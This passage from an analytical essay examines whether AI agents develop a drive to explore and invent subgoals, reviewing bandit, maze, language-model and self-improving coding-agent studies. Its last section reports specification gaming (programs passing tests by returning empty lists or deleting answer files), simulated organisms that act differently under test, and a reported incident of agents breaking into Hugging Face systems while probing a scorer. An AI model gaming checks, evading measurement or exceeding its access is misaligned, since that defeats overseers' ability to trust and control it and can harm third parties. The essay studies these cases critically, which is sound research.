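| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.04 | –0.07 | –0.08 |

The agent beat both standard methods. Rentschler and Roberts expected this in short games, because those methods are designed to do well in the long run. The agent's advantage over random play disappeared when the arms changed after every pull. It also disappeared when the researchers cut the agent's memory from 64 to 32 tokens (short units of text), which lowered the score from 0.55 to about zero.

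Rentschler and Roberts conclude that agents stop exploring when problems don't recur or the agent lacks memory. But they measured exploration mainly by the reward it brings, which can't show whether the agent stopped exploring. If a bandit's arms change after every pull, an agent can't learn anything useful from them, so one that experiments constantly will score the same as one that never does. The results show when exploration increases reward, but are weaker evidence about when the agent explores.

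In a second test, which shows the agent's behaviour more directly, the agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Rentschler and Roberts describe wide exploration in the early attempts, followed by more efficient routes, but their counts only partly support this. The agent spent 85% of its time on its starting square and the one below it in the first three attempts, compared with 73% in attempts 8 to 30. The clearest change is that its time in holes fell from 9% to almost none. The agent was learning from its mistakes, but that doesn't establish that it went looking for information.

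Removing the third condition, so that training counted only the reward from the current pull, had surprisingly little effect on the slot machine task. The agent still varied its choices at first and became more consistent with experience, and its score hardly fell. Rentschler and Roberts suggest, but have not proved, that the network's estimates fluctuate with the exact contents of its memory, and that this works much like Thompson sampling. If they are right, the agent explored by accident, since its training gave no value to information, and this exploration belongs with random actions rather than with Omohundro's drive. In the grid, however, counting rewards from later attempts raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67, which suggests that some of the exploration there served later reward.

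The agent also had help from random actions, which produced all of its training data and the record that filled its memory before each test. It learned from reward alone how to use what it found, but it didn't make the discoveries it learned from.

### When exploring costs reward at first

An agent that has to explore for itself during training can learn not to explore. Norman and Clune (2023) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit* how this happens when exploring lowers immediate reward and raises later reward only if the agent makes good use of what it finds.

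Suppose the paperclip agent has 100 hours, a bending machine that makes 50 clips an hour, and ten untested machines. The best of the ten makes 150 clips an hour, but some of the others spoil clips, so testing each for an hour adds no clips on net. If the agent then used the best machine for the remaining 90 hours, it would make 13,500 clips, compared with 5,000 if it used the bending machine for all 100 hours.

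An untrained agent hasn't yet learned to go back to the best machine. To beat bending wire, it must use that machine for more than 37% of the 90 hours, assuming it makes nothing in the rest. An agent that picks among the ten machines at random will use the best one only 10% of the time. Until the agent gets much better at returning to the best machine, exploring lowers its reward, so training teaches it to avoid the new machines. It then never gets the practice that would have made exploring worthwhile.

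Norman and Clune tested this with a slot machine on which one arm always paid half a point. The other arms averaged zero across games, but in any one game the best of them usually paid more than half a point. In four of five training runs, RL², a standard meta-reinforcement learning method, learned to pull only the safe arm, earning 50 points in 100 pulls. Norman and Clune's own method, First-Explore, averaged 127.7. When they lowered the safe arm's payment to zero, RL² learned to explore and scored well, so the safe payment had kept it from exploring.

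The same problem appeared in a maze with three reward locations. Each had a 30% chance of giving a point and otherwise took one away, and the agent had to visit a location to find out which it did. RL² and another method, VariBAD, learned to spin in place and scored zero in every test. HyperX, which adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training, averaged only 0.07. First-Explore averaged 0.47, and the highest possible average was 0.64.

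First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies. One tries to get as much reward as possible from the current attempt. The other explores, and training reinforces it when the first policy does better afterwards. After training, the designers test how many exploratory attempts to make before switching to the first policy. This removes the penalty for exploring before the agent is skilled enough to benefit, but it also makes the exploring policy ignore downsides of exploring that a rational agent would weigh. Norman and Clune warn that a robot cook built this way might damage the kitchen or hurt someone while trying a new recipe.

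In the slot-machine game, agents given standard training didn't explore, even though exploring could more than double their reward. The modest version of Omohundro's claim was therefore true in that game, but it would have been wrong to predict that trained agents would search. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA may have succeeded because its tasks never required it to give up reward to learn, but they did not test this.

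### Language models from 2024 to 2025

A language-model agent reads a record of what has happened so far and writes its next action. It has learned from a vast amount of human text, including descriptions of how to explore, so it might not need to learn to explore through reward. Early models made poor use of this knowledge.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to choose among buttons that gave rewards at different rates. In the main version, one of the five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 played 500 rounds in each of 20 runs. In more than 60% of the runs, it never pressed the best button again after the early rounds.

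A rational agent that discounts the future heavily can also abandon the best option permanently, as the paperclip agent did with the stamping press. GPT-4, however, was asked to maximise its total over all 500 rounds, and two standard bandit algorithms rarely made the same mistake. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at balancing exploration and exploitation, summarised each button's results, and told it to reason step by step. This is weak evidence that the model searches on its own, because the prompt suggested exploring.

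In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied three faults behind such failures. Models settle too soon on the best option found so far (greediness), repeat whichever action appears most often in the record (frequency bias), and fail to act on knowledge they have (the "knowing-doing gap"). After reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, models explored more and made better decisions in games including slot machines and tic-tac-toe.

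Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, found that reinforcement learning can also make an agent's attempts at a given task more alike. They saw this when they gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, ordinary training on puzzles and a simulated shopping site.

They then applied meta-reinforcement learning. The agent had up to three attempts at each task and wrote a reflection after each failure to guide its next attempt. If $R_n$ is the reward from attempt $n$, training maximised

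$$E\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3\right]$$

With $\gamma$ at its usual setting of 0.6, success on the second attempt counted for 0.6 and on the third for 0.36. The table compares this method, LaMer, with the best version of ordinary training.

| Task | Training | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 55.9% |
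| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper, where the player has to work out which covered squares hide mines, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt but much better by the third. If each success is worth one point, the formula gives LaMer about 0.60 and ordinary training about 0.54, so the later gain outweighed the early loss. With $\gamma$ below about 0.36, ordinary training would have scored higher.

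Jiang and colleagues attribute the LaMer agent's weaker first attempts to exploration, but less practice could also explain them. To keep the amount of training equal, they gave the ordinary agent 24 separate attempts at each task and the LaMer agent eight sequences of three, so the ordinary agent had three times as much practice at first attempts.

Better use of failure also explains part of LaMer's success. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the player can see everything, so the agent gained by learning from failed plans rather than by uncovering hidden facts. When it could remember its attempts but not its written reflections, its success rate within three attempts fell from 55.9% to 34.8%, below the rate for ordinary training. LaMer's advantage carried over to household tasks that neither agent had trained on. For example, it succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object,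 compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

These results probably differ from those of Schmied and colleagues because of how often the same problem recurs. A slot-machine player faces the same arms many times in one game, so trying an unfamiliar arm can lead to more reward before the game ends. In ordinary training on MineSweeper, each attempt is separate, so an agent gains nothing from learning about a board it will never play again.

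### Tests of models in 2026

Later models still often explore too little. *OdysseyArena* (2026) includes a manual analysis of 47 failures by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 of them, the model settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives systematically. In 27, including some of the same failures, it failed to use evidence it had already gathered. The analysis covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model explores well.

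*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) argues that agents leave much of their environment unexamined because designers usually train them to finish a task in as few steps as possible. Too little exploration can then hold back training, as it did for an agent learning simulated science tasks by reinforcement learning in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026).

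The most demanding of these tests gave frontier models a goal but no method. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated laboratory, where they control a robot arm and read instruments through cameras. Its 35 experiments include finding the concentration of an acid and the strength of gravity on the bench. The agent decides what to measure and when it has enough readings. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the seven agents, with a success rate of 41.4%, while four had success rates below 9%.

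Five of the tasks ask for the best result the equipment allows, such as a bridge that carries as much weight as possible. The textbook design typically falls short because the equipment differs from the textbook in hidden ways, so an agent has good reason to try variations. In 80% of runs on these tasks, agents measured at most one design. Gao and colleagues attribute this to poor experimental method. Unwillingness to search may not be the only cause, since some agents may have measured nothing because they couldn't work the arm, and each trial took simulated time. But the result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to look for better methods.

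Agents also failed for reasons other than searching too little. In about half of their failed runs, the strongest agents had enough readings but submitted an inaccurate result or left the experiment incomplete.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents don't explore out of curiosity. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so an agent that generates many ideas and tests them in any order is only sampling from the same model in different ways. They describe two agents investigating a new material. One tests its ideas in arbitrary order and adds each failure to its record. The other keeps competing hypotheses, predicts what each experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, and runs the one that would teach it most. Amayuelas and colleagues would call only the second agent curious, and only if what it learns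 outlasts its immediate context.

This argument is about design and includes no new experiment. AdA's weights also stayed fixed during its tests, yet it tried combinations and used the results to improve. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model's processing of its context could meet some of their requirements. Their definition of curiosity also excludes any agent whose actions depend entirely on task reward, so an agent with exactly the drive Omohundro described would not count. Even if they are right about curiosity, language models could still have an instrumental reason to search.

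### Exploring without a task

People explore well without instructions. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compared adults, children and reinforcement-learning agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. The people played for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score, while the agents trained for a million steps. Some agents had an intrinsic reward for either visiting varied states or gaining information. Others had a reward tailored to the game's structure.

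Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures, which included how much of the map they visited and how many achievements they unlocked. The agents with the tailored reward beat those with intrinsic rewards on most measures, and unlocked about as many achievements per game as adults did. The designers had based the tailored reward on the achievements, so they had already identified the useful steps. The result therefore doesn't show that task reward is enough to produce exploration. No agent in the experiment had only a distant goal and had to work out the steps for itself.

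Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves, such as "I need meat!" Children who voiced goals in a larger share of their remarks explored more successfully, but there was no such link in adults, and the result is preliminary. The children were setting their own goals, but they had no final goal to work towards, so it isn't clear that these were subgoals.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) similarly put language-model agents in simulated households, science tasks and a crafting game for up to 100 steps, with no task except to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible. They then measured how much of a prepared list of places, objects and other facts each agent discovered. Agents trained only on tasks often stopped exploring early, covered a limited part of the environment, or kept returning to a few familiar states.

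This is evidence that ordinary task training doesn't reliably teach agents to explore, even when someone asks them to. Ye and colleagues improved exploration by alternating task training with training that rewarded coverage directly. Agents trained this way also did better on later tasks if they first had time to explore and summarize what they found. They can't have gathered this information for the sake of those tasks, because they didn't yet know about them.

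An instrumental drive serves a goal, so activity without a goal is not evidence for one. The agents that Ye and colleagues studied were following an instruction to explore. A language model that explored without any instruction might be imitating people in its training text or repeating a habit that training had rewarded. Inactivity without a goal would not be evidence against the drive either. The paperclip agent has reason to look into stamping only because its goal is to make paperclips, and without that goal it would have no reason to do anything.

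A better test would give an agent a goal without mentioning exploration, then check whether it stops searching when the information becomes useless, as in the example of the press that leaves the factory. Rentschler and Roberts came close by varying how long the arms stayed the same, but a full test would also need to measure how much the agent searched, not only the reward it earned.

### Choosing options, planning steps and inventing subgoals

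The best evidence is for agents learning to choose well among options they already have. In several experiments, agents with no bonus for novelty learned to try unfamiliar options and then stick with good ones. Whether they learn this depends heavily on how designers train them. In one case, RL² learned to pull only the safe arm of a slot machine. The skill is also narrow, because a slot-machine player can see every arm from the start and never has to think of a new one.

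There is also good evidence that agents can break a given task into subgoals. On five of the laboratory tasks, Gao and colleagues had software carry out every operation an agent requested. Three agents that had succeeded at most 20% of the time then succeeded at least 70% of the time. Telling the agents which method to use didn't raise any of their success rates, so they struggled mainly with handling the equipment, not planning the steps. But these were mostly textbook experiments, and a language model may have learned the steps from textbooks. AdA didn't learn from human text, so its ability to find and combine the right objects is better evidence that reward alone can teach an agent to work through intermediate steps.

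There is much less evidence that agents invent subgoals nobody supplied, although inventing them is the part of Omohundro's claim that his other drives don't cover. One of AdA's 30 hand-made tasks required it to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in its training world. Human players could solve it, but AdA couldn't. Amayuelas and colleagues distinguish answering given questions from coming up with good ones, and say that developers have concentrated on answering. Unsanctioned actions by language-model agents may include invented subgoals. Clear evidence would have to rule out both the designers and the training text as the source of the idea, and none of these experiments does that.

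## Do agents that search for novelty outcompete agents that pursue goals?

Pursuing a goal directly can make it harder to reach. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive, and their remedy is to stop measuring progress towards the goal and look for anything new.

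If searching for novelty works better than pursuing a goal, that may be a problem for Omohundro's account, in which agents look for new subgoals only to serve a goal they already have.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley worked with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make slightly altered copies of the best candidates in a population and test them. The best candidates are usually the ones closest to the goal. Novelty search uses the same procedure but favours the candidates that behave most differently from earlier ones.

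The designer first decides how to describe behaviour, for example by the place where a robot stops. The algorithm then compares each new candidate with the current population and with an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they appeared. The candidate's score is its average distance from the $k$ most similar ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of candidate $x$. High-scoring candidates reproduce, and any candidate that scores above a threshold joins the archive, so later candidates get little credit for repeating its behaviour.

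Suppose an engineer evolves designs for a paperclip machine. If she selects for clips per hour, she will discard a crude stamping press that makes fewer clips than an existing wire bender. Novelty search would keep the press because no earlier machine stamped anything. A later version of the press might then make more clips than the wire bender.

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in two mazes that had dead ends close to the exit. Each robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit, and a small neural network steered it. They selected robots for stopping near the exit, for stopping somewhere new, or at random, with 40 runs of each method and up to 250,000 robots per run.

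| Selection | Medium maze: runs that succeeded | Medium maze: average robots tested | Hard maze: runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it. Selecting robots for closeness to the exit therefore did no better than selecting them at random.

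Novelty search also did better at evolving two-legged robots that could walk. Over 50 runs, its best robots travelled an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when Lehman and Stanley selected for distance. Selecting for distance can favour robots that fall forwards as far as possible. Novelty search soon ran out of new ways for the robots to fall, and after that the easiest way to do something new was to stay upright.

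### Where it stops working

Novelty search did not reward robots for approaching the exit, but its designers chose to describe each robot by where it stopped because the goal was a place. When they described robots only by their distance from the exit, two robots in different corridors could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Other descriptions were less harmful. Recording 200 positions along each robot's route made no significant difference, and dividing the maze into a four-by-four grid made the search about three times slower.

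Novelty search rarely succeeded when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, which let robots wander into unlimited empty space. It succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. A robot outside the maze can always stop somewhere new without learning anything about corridors.

Like a maze without outer walls, the real world places few limits on the new things a paperclip agent could do. It could make clips from cheese, repaint the factory, or memorise train timetables. Novelty alone is therefore likely to be a poor guide in the setting where Omohundro expected his agents to operate, although a misleading measure of progress would be too.

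Rewarding both novelty and progress toward the goal sometimes helps. The student project *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty* found that this was more efficient than rewarding either alone in mazes without outer walls. Lehman and Stanley describe a separate replication of the original maze experiment, in which novelty search alone found solutions fastest and the combination found more exact ones. They caution against concluding that novelty search is "better", since it has no tendency to refine a solution once it finds one.

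### Do the mazes refute Omohundro's drives?

These results suggest an objection to Omohundro's whole account. If processes that search for novelty find better methods than agents that pursue stable, coherent goals, the novelty-seekers should win wherever the two compete, and the drives he describes would belong to a kind of agent that doesn't last.

An agent can consistently prefer futures that contain more new things, just as a knowledge-seeking agent consistently prefers futures in which it learns more, so the objection is wrong to treat novelty-seeking as necessarily incoherent. If such agents outcompeted others, their success would not refute expected utility theory, but they would be searching as a final goal, not as a means to something else.

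An agent can have Omohundro's drives without being perfectly coherent. Animals have inconsistent preferences that a trader could exploit, yet they protect themselves, gather food and look for better places to live. Evidence that other agents outcompete perfectly coherent ones would weaken Omohundro's argument for the drives, but it wouldn't show that agents lack them.

A second reply is that goal-directed agents will seek novelty anyway, because learning increases their power on average. This is too broad, since information is useful to an agent only if it could change a decision. A robot that stops at another empty spot outside the maze has done something new but learned almost nothing about where the exit is. Seeking novelty is most likely to produce useful information when an agent has little idea where to look.

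The best reply is that the experiments compare novelty search with a method that can't plan. The goal was to reach the exit, and straight-line distance to it was only a measure of progress. The measure failed in the hard maze, but the algorithm couldn't detect this, so it kept selecting robots in the same dead ends. An agent that wanted to reach the exit could notice that the measure was misleading and stop using it while keeping its goal.

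Bayesian optimisation, one method of this kind, models how results depend on a design, then chooses the next test based on both its expected result and how uncertain that result is. But Lehman and Stanley did not test it in the mazes, and modelling a space of neural networks that keep growing would take a lot of computing power. So the maze results don't refute Omohundro, but this reply doesn't show that a planner would have won.

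A goal-directed agent could also use novelty search as a tool. If someone convinces the paperclip agent that novelty search finds better machines, it can run the search on a computer, test the results, and build the machine that makes the most clips. Lehman and Stanley similarly wanted a robot that could reach the exit, so they ran novelty search and had the program check whether each robot reached it. Using novelty search this way would be an example of the creativity drive.

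### Would the user of the tool survive?

The tool argument assumes that an agent using search as a tool can compete with rivals that only search. If all of the agent's success comes from the search, then planning, checking results and protecting a goal use resources without helping it, and a rival that does none of these could grow faster. The goal-directed agent might therefore not be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare rival could spread through a population of such agents. Biology offers some support for this. Bacteria and humans are successful even though they are far from perfect maximisers of expected utility, perhaps because the benefits of perfect consistency don't justify the energy it takes.

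Small differences in growth can become large differences in output over time. Suppose two kinds of factory start with equal output and reinvest what they earn. One grows by 10% a year. The other spends a little of its income checking whether each discovery serves its goal, so it grows by 9.8%. After 1,000 years, the second kind would have only about 14% of total output. But if checking saved the second kind from enough useless projects to raise its growth to 10.2%, the first kind would end up with about 14% instead. Scarce computing power is therefore a reason to avoid aimless search as well as planning that uses a lot of computation.

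The maze experiments don't show which effect is larger, because the experimenters chose to let agents reproduce for being novel. In a market or an ecosystem, agents grow by gaining money or energy or by copying themselves, and an agent that makes endless discoveries but uses none of them gains little and makes few copies. Lehman and Stanley themselves say there is no evidence that natural evolution is explicitly a search for novelty. A new form can persist in nature as long as it survives and reproduces.

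Competition of this kind should favour agents that search and then exploit what they find, as Omohundro predicted. It gives less support to his assumption that these agents will have stable goals, because an agent whose goal gradually shifted from making paperclips to making a more profitable product might grow faster than one whose goal stayed the same.

Almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so defenders of the Bayesian ideal could reply that any successful organism is approximately maximising something, but that reply may be empty. AI Impacts gives a better one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that describing behaviour as coherent doesn't show that it is coherent, and that coherence can affect which behaviour is likely even if it rules none out. The dispute is then about how strongly competition favours coherent agents, which the maze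 experiments don't measure.

A more radical view holds that endless selection would turn the search for intelligence and new abilities into a final goal, because any other goal would put an agent at a disadvantage. But an agent that values searching for its own sake will waste resources by searching even when the results are useless. A built-in desire to search, like human curiosity, does save the effort of working out when to search. Selection could therefore favour either this kind of agent or one that searches only to serve other goals, depending on how often searching is useful and how hard that is to calculate.

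### Searchers that can reason

Coding agents that rewrite themselves are a more relevant test than the maze robots, because they help decide what to try next and the robots did not. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the researchers used tests instead.

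The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. Only the code changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had learned, for example, to edit parts of files instead of replacing them whole, and to attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt.

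An agent is more likely to be picked if it has a high score and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with simpler versions of the system. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from the scores on the full test.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
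| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row, where the system always builds on the best agent, is the closest equivalent to selecting for closeness in the maze. This method did worse, even though the agents could study their failures and reason about what to change. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, so always building on the highest scorer would have ended that line. Over three runs on Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is larger than its variation between runs.

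The system still pursues a goal, since the score on a fixed benchmark helps decide which agents reproduce, and it has no measure of novelty. Its preference for agents with few offspring works like the reinforcement-learning bonus for states an agent has rarely visited. The comparison shows that a goal-directed search can do better by keeping some weaker candidates. It is weak evidence about whether an agent would plan such a search well, because a fixed formula outside the agents' control chose the parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single objective constrains the system, and suggest that the tasks could evolve along with the agents.

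Building a better editing tool is a subgoal of solving coding tasks, and these agents thought of it themselves. But the system told them to propose an improvement, and human programmers had built similar tools before, so this is weaker evidence of a spontaneous drive to search for new subgoals than it looks.

### Judging ancestors by their descendants

Later systems have tried to predict which agents will have good descendants. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40% of its tasks but its descendants average 35%, while another solves 30% and its descendants average 45%. Picking the highest scorer would select the first agent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually select the second once it had enough results.

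Lehman and Stanley used novelty as a stand-in for stepping stones because they assumed nobody could tell in advance which candidates would lead to better ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates this from experience. It doesn't plan the way a person would, but it rates each candidate by what may come of it, in order to improve the final score.

Liu and colleagues added two ways of learning from the archive. An agent can look for a weakness that appears in several of its own attempts, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. By changing only the code around a fixed model, they raised the model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. A different model scored 96.9% with the improved code. They measure an agent's value by its expected success on the tasks, so the goal remains fixed.

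*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two more successors. Group-Evolving Agents combines agents from different branches, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent together with a reviewer that gives feedback before the agent takes the full Polyglot test. Evolving the reviewer comes closer to a search whose standards change as it goes on, though the benchmark is still the final test.

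The original Darwin Gödel Machine had one other fixed part, a handwritten procedure that turned test results into an instruction about what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure as well. The system improved at coding, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. What it learned about making improvements also helped in a new field, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Versions without an archive of earlier agents made little or no progress. The main experiments still used fixed tests and a fixed rule for choosing parents, and the researchers say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

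### What makes a search open-ended?

Several of these systems aim at open-endedness, which researchers define in different ways. Lehman and Stanley proposed defining it as the continual production of novelty. A population of robots that kept stopping at slightly different points in a maze would meet this definition, though Lehman and Stanley admit a human observer would find the result underwhelming.

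Hughes and colleagues set a stricter standard. A system is open-ended, from the point of view of a particular observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer has a model that predicts what the system will produce. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the model's error in predicting the item produced at time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ such that

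$$E[\ell(t,T')] > E[\ell(t,T)]$$

So whatever the observer has seen, something harder to predict is always still to come. The system is learnable if, for any times $t < t' < T$,

$$E[\ell(t',T)] < E[\ell(t,T)]$$

A sequence is learnable if seeing more of the earlier items always makes a later one easier to predict. A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely. If the television instead keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, it isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

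Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aviation would find nothing new in them, but an engineering student could find them both new and learnable. DeepMind's agent AdA kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

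An agent with one fixed goal can be open-ended under this definition, which doesn't require a system to seek novelty. One of the main examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. It improved by playing against itself, with the goal of winning. Novelty search in an empty field, by contrast, might not be open-ended.

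Hughes and colleagues argue that artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By definition, such a system could perform a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. To reach that level, it would have to discover things people don't know, and training on ever larger fixed collections of human data is unlikely to be enough. It would need to propose explanations, test them against evidence, and decide what to learn from next.

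The argument makes a persuasive case that AI needs to make discoveries, but a weaker case that it needs to keep making them forever. A system that surpassed people at every task and then stopped learning would remain superhuman until people caught up, even though, like AdA, it would have been open-ended only for a time. If AI does need the ability to keep making discoveries, developers have a reason to build it, but that doesn't show that any agent with a goal will acquire it.

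A search that never stops finding new things may also be very hard to build. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, describe natural evolution as a single process that has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years, and say that no evolutionary algorithm had come close. Even the most sophisticated algorithms eventually ran out of new things to find. A simulated world called Geb passed a formal test of open-endedness, yet observers saw little more than creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster.

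### Developers choose which agents spread

Competition among AI agents currently depends largely on the people who build them. A coding agent spreads when a developer copies it or a customer buys it, so selection among agents depends partly on what developers want.

Researchers build self-improving systems partly to save human work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, open *Hyperagents* by saying that these systems are meant to reduce reliance on human engineering. The earlier *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper noted that the best commercial coding agents often depended on techniques that teams of experts had developed by hand. A system that finds those techniques itself could replace some of that labour, although one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in language model fees.

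Search could also make a company's products cheaper. The model that reached 93.3% in Liu and colleagues' experiment outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on Polyglot with an estimated 117 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models generally take less computing power to run, so a company could profit from a search that finds code good enough to make up for a model's smaller size.

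These are reasons to build agents that find their own intermediate tasks, within limits. In all of these experiments, people chose the final task and the measure of success. A developer benefits when an agent discovers that it needs a better editing tool, but not from a discovery that is merely new. Commercial pressure can also discourage searching, because a customer who wants a bug fixed quickly has little use for an agent that first spends hours building a better editor.

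## What risks does the search for new subgoals create?

An agent that looks for better ways to reach its goal may find one that breaks a rule nobody thought to write down. It may do permanent damage while finding out what works, or keep pursuing a subgoal that is no longer useful. The paperclip agent could do any of these things while making paperclips as its owner asked, without hostility towards anyone.

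### Methods that break unwritten rules

A paperclip agent that can place orders, write code and sign contracts has far more options than its owner will have considered. It might cut down other people's fences for the steel, or keep a machine running after the safety guard has fallen off. The owner never forbade these actions because no human employee would have needed to be told not to do them.

Researchers who use evolutionary algorithms often run into this problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of it. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by altering copies of them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program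 that always returned an empty list. This program passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and because of a flaw in the tests, it and all the others in the population then got perfect scores.

A longer search is more likely to turn up methods like these. Suppose one possible method in a thousand breaks an unwritten rule and also makes more clips than any acceptable method. An agent that tries five methods has a 0.5% chance of finding one, an agent that tries 50 has a 5% chance, and one that tries 500 has a 39% chance. An agent that cares only about the number of clips will adopt such a method whenever it finds one. Agents with long futures have the most reason to search, so they also run the highest risk.

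One could reasonably blame the instructions rather than the search. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled out the empty list. Lehman and colleagues classify these cases as misspecified fitness functions, and report that changing the function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually solved the problem in GenProg. GenProg also lacked the kind of drive Omohundro described. It had no foresight and weighed no alternatives, and selection simply kept an alteration that happened to produce the empty list.

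Better instructions reduce the risk, but it is hard to know when they are good enough. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model did not rule out. They corrected the model, and the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. They knew the laws but had never needed to list every impossible arrangement.

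Charles Ofria had similar trouble when he tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed any that was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway. The organisms had no intent to deceive him, but some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, so the test gave false results. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, and some of these still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along whole lines of descent.

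Unlike these systems, language-model agents can notice many limits that nobody wrote down. GenProg had no information about what a sorting program is for, while a language model has usually learned from enough text about sorting to recognise that returning an empty list is wrong. Whether an agent respects the limits it notices depends on whether its goal gives them any weight.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. If METR is right, the break-in was a subgoal in service of the test, as Omohundro's account would predict. But the agents had already been assigned to look for ways into computers, so they didn't need to invent that kind of activity. The incident is therefore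 weak evidence that agents start searching for new subgoals on their own.

A badly specified task and a drive to search can both help explain why an agent uses a forbidden method. The specification determines whether the method would raise the agent's score, but the agent still has to find it by searching. Researchers could look for the drive by applying the earlier test to the same agents on an ordinary task and seeing whether they stop investigating the scorer when nothing they learn could affect their result.

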